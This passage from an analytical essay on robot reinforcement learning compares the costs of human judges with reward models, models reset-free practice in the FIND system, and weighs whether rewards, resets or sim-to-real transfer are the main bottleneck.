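| Robometer | 1 hour of setup (est.) | None, or 120 to 512 for a check | 1 | Up to 10,000 (est.) | 0.35 s (est.) | 40 minutes |
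| ReWiND | About 100 demonstrations, shared between tasks | One success signal per episode | 1 | One per step (est.) | Under 0.35 s (est.) | 1 hour |

### When a person is cheaper than a reward model

Suppose a developer has $K$ tasks with $N$ training episodes each. A person's judgement costs $h$ per episode and a model's costs $m$. The model also has a one-off cost $F$ and a setup cost $A$ for each task, and a person audits a share $a$ of its judgements. The two totals are

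$$C_{\text{person}}=KNh,\qquad C_{\text{model}}=F+K\bigl[A+N(m+ah)\bigr]$$

so the model is cheaper when

$$K\Bigl[N\bigl((1-a)h-m\bigr)-A\Bigr]>F$$

At 10 seconds and $30 an hour, $h$ is 8.3 cents. Let $m$ be 1 cent and $a$ be 10%. Setup takes an engineer an hour for wording and thresholds, plus 120 labelled episodes for a check, so $A$ is $110. The model then saves 6.5 cents per episode. With a free published model ($F=0$), it has to judge about 1,700 episodes per task to pay for its setup:

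| Episodes per task | Person | Published model, with setup and audits |
|---|---|---|
| 106, as in RoboReward's trials | $9 | $112 |
| 456, as in FIND's six-hour run | $38 | $118 |
| 1,700 | $142 | $141 |
| 5,040, as in one run by Luo and colleagues | $420 | $202 |

Adding tasks helps only if each task has enough episodes. At 456 episodes per task, the expression in square brackets is negative, so using the model loses money on every task. At 5,040 episodes, it saves about $218 per task. If adapting the model took 200 hours of engineering, or $20,000, the developer would need about 92 such tasks to recover that cost.

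Using more robots helps if they can share the setup. Ten robots that each practise the same task for 456 episodes produce 4,560 episodes, well past the break-even point. But a threshold chosen for one robot may not suit another, as Chen found with RoboJev, and the saving disappears if every robot needs its own setup.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the same applied to judging robot videos, a 1-cent judgement would cost less than a tenth of a cent a year later. But the break-even point would fall only from about 1,700 to 1,500 episodes, because most of the model's cost is human time for setup and audits. Cutting the engineer's hour to six minutes would lower the break-even point to about 300.

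Cheaper queries matter much more when the model scores every step. At 1 cent each, 10,000 scores cost $100, and a 13-fold price drop would cut that to about $8. A person taking 10 seconds per step would need about 28 hours, so human judging isn't a realistic alternative for dense rewards.

The calculation also assumes that both rewards train equally good policies. In RoboReward's toy-monkey task, the policy trained on a person's judgements was more successful, and those judgements were also cheaper, since the labelling cost only about $9. But if a task needs five ratings per episode, as SIMA 2's human evaluations did, the break-even point falls to about 400 episodes.

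### Judging and resetting together

A person who resets the scene after each attempt is already watching the robot and can judge the result in a few more seconds, so automating only the judgement saves little. Automating only the resets has a similar problem, because someone still has to judge every episode.

Suppose an episode takes 47 seconds, as in FIND's run, judging takes 10 seconds and resetting takes 20. Suppose also that automatic resets fail as often as in that run, 30 times in 456 episodes, and that each failure takes a person a minute to fix. The estimates below assume that robots wait for the person and never need help at the same moment:

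| What is automatic | Human work per 1,000 episodes | Robots one person could keep busy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3 hours | 2.6 |
| Judging | 5.6 hours | 3.4 |
| Resetting | 3.9 hours | 4.4 |
| Both | 1.1 hours | 13 |

Automating both saves much more work than automating either alone. Robots sometimes need help at the same time, so in practice one person could probably supervise fewer than 13. The saving is also smaller than it seems with a single robot, because the person has to stay nearby even if the robot needs help only once every 12 minutes.

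### Attempts to do without resets

Researchers have tried to remove resets for years, and Fang and colleagues describe several earlier approaches. Leave No Trace (2017) trains one policy for the task and another to restore the scene. Later work chose tasks so that each one ends where the next begins. MEDAL++ (2023) learns both to do a task and to undo it. But restoring a scene can be harder than the original task. A robot that struggles to pick up a mug from its usual place may be unable to pick it up at all once it has rolled onto its side.

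FIND has the robot practise whatever the current scene allows. If the drawer is open after one episode, the robot can practise closing it. Fang and colleagues tested this with a robot arm and eight tasks in four reversible pairs: opening and closing a drawer, putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking cubes, and hanging up a mug and taking it down. Each episode goes as follows:

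1. The VLM looks at the scene, and the system rules out tasks that are impossible in it.
2. A program picks one of the remaining tasks at random, favouring those that the robot often fails.
3. The robot attempts the task.
4. The VLM compares the images from before and after the attempt and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure.
5. The result serves as the reward and updates the task's recent success rate.

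The success rate $\hat p_i$ covers the last 20 attempts at task $i$. Among the set of possible tasks $\mathcal F$, the probability of choosing task $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal F}w_j},\qquad w_i=\max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_i)$$

With three tasks and recent success rates of 90%, 50% and 20%, the probabilities of selecting them are about 7%, 36% and 57%. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the probability of selecting a mastered task above zero, so the system can detect if the robot gets worse at it.

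The robot starts with $\pi_{0.5}$, a general robot policy that Fang and colleagues first trained on 50 demonstrations per task. During practice, this policy stays fixed while a small network learns corrections to its actions. The robot uses a correction only if its estimated value exceeds the original action's by a set margin.

Over five training runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9% in separate tests judged by people. The VLM's estimate at the end of practice was 70.4%, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit errors in the VLM's judgments. The policy improved much less without either the preference for difficult tasks or the test on corrections.

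In the six-hour run, people provided no rewards but had to restore the scene 30 times. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had left objects where it could not easily separate them, and in two it had pushed an object out of reach. Most of these situations were rare in the robot's training data, so it had learned little about recovering from them.

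The VLM's perfect score on 100 image pairs doesn't rule out errors, since a judge with a 3% error rate would get all 100 right about 5% of the time. FIND also started with a fairly capable policy, which makes such errors less harmful. If the judge accepted every success and 3% of failures, about 98% of rewarded episodes would be real successes for a policy that succeeds 55% of the time, but only 64% for one that succeeds 5% of the time. In FIND, a false success also raises the task's recorded success rate, so the robot practises that task less often.

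Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on tasks that set up other tasks. Opening a drawer sets up closing it, but a robot that has cracked an egg can't continue with the same egg. People also chose the eight tasks and defined when each was possible.

### The work that remains

Someone still has to write the task instruction, and a short one may not be enough for a reward model. When Liang and colleagues gave Robometer a video of a robot making coffee with only a brief instruction, its progress score stalled and sometimes fell. With a detailed instruction that covered steps such as inserting the pod and closing the lid, the score rose steadily. This was a single example, but it suggests that automating the reward can replace writing code with writing precise instructions.

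People also choose thresholds and time limits. In Robometer's bowl task, an episode ended in success when the model's success probability exceeded 0.6, and in failure after 240 steps. For RoboReward, the threshold was a score of 5 out of 5. These values may not suit another task, as the drawer experiments showed for Robometer's threshold.

Testing a policy can take more human judgements than scoring its training episodes by hand would have. Fang and colleagues had people judge 20 attempts at each of eight tasks at every checkpoint, which took 160 judgements per training run. Across all five runs, that made 800 judgements per checkpoint, compared with 456 episodes in the whole six-hour run. A company might test less often than researchers do, but without any human tests it would have only the VLM's judgements as evidence that the robot had improved.

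A person or device must also be able to stop the robot. A reward model could help by detecting failures as they happen. Liang and colleagues tested one, Robometer, on 100 episodes, 70 of which were failures. Its average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of failures caught and the share of alarms that are real. But a detector that always raised the alarm would score about 0.82 on these episodes, so the result doesn't show that Robometer can be used to decide when to stop a robot. A useful alarm would also have to come before the damage.

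Changing the hardware can prevent some of these stops. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) trained a policy in simulation to pick up objects with a rigid gripper, then ran it on a physical robot with a flexible one. When the table was 6 millimetres higher than expected, safety stops fell from 53.3% of attempts with a rigid gripper to 16.7% with the flexible one, and successful lifts rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. The improvement required no change to the reward or the policy. But a safety stop in one of every six attempts is still too many for a robot that practises alone.

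### Are rewards the main bottleneck?

Lee and colleagues conclude from their RoboReward experiments that "reward modeling is a key bottleneck for real-world RL". Their best evidence is a comparison in which only the source of the reward differed. Policies trained on a person's judgements did better than those trained on the reward model's, especially on the monkey task. A perfect reward model would not have solved every problem, though, because the robot still failed a quarter of its monkey trials after training on human judgements, and people had to be present in every condition.

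Fang and colleagues name two bottlenecks, judging success and resetting the scene. Their results suggest that resetting the scene can be the harder one once a policy is fairly capable. On their eight tasks, a general VLM judged success almost perfectly, but the robot still needed a person's help five times an hour.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argues that robot learning will follow the path of language models, which first learn by imitation and then improve through reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments. Robots trained by imitation are still unreliable, and he considers it impractical for people to correct them on every new task. He is highly confident that the best approach will be to reconstruct real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, train the policy there with reinforcement learning, and transfer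 it back to the robot.

This would greatly reduce several of the costs above, because a simulator can reset a scene instantly, run many copies at once and read the drawer's position directly. But a person or a model would still have to define success by writing a check for each reconstructed scene, and those checks can be wrong too.

World Labs, which develops models that generate 3D scenes, acquired the simulation start-up SceniX in July (*Building Worlds That Train Robots*, 2026). SceniX creates many controllable simulated variations of a real robot and its surroundings for training and testing. World Labs argues that preparing robots on physical hardware takes substantial manual effort for each new task or environment. It has a commercial interest in that argument, and its announcement gives no figures for how much labour the simulations save.

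The main objection is that policies often work less well outside the simulator. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) writes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that simulation worked well for teaching robots to walk but works less well for many other tasks. The start-up Figure, for example, reported that its robot walked without any adjustments after training in simulation. In Hughes's manipulation results, however, an error of 6 millimetres in the table's height made the rigid gripper fail most of its lifts, even though the training had deliberately varied the simulated conditions.

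The most important problem depends on where the robot learns. In a simulator, success is usually easy to check, and it is harder to build accurate scenes and transfer the policy to a physical robot. When a physical robot trains for an hour with a person beside it, human judgements cost a few dollars, so a better reward model would save little money. Reward accuracy matters most when robots practise for days with little supervision, because no one is there to notice if the arm starts opening the wrong drawer.
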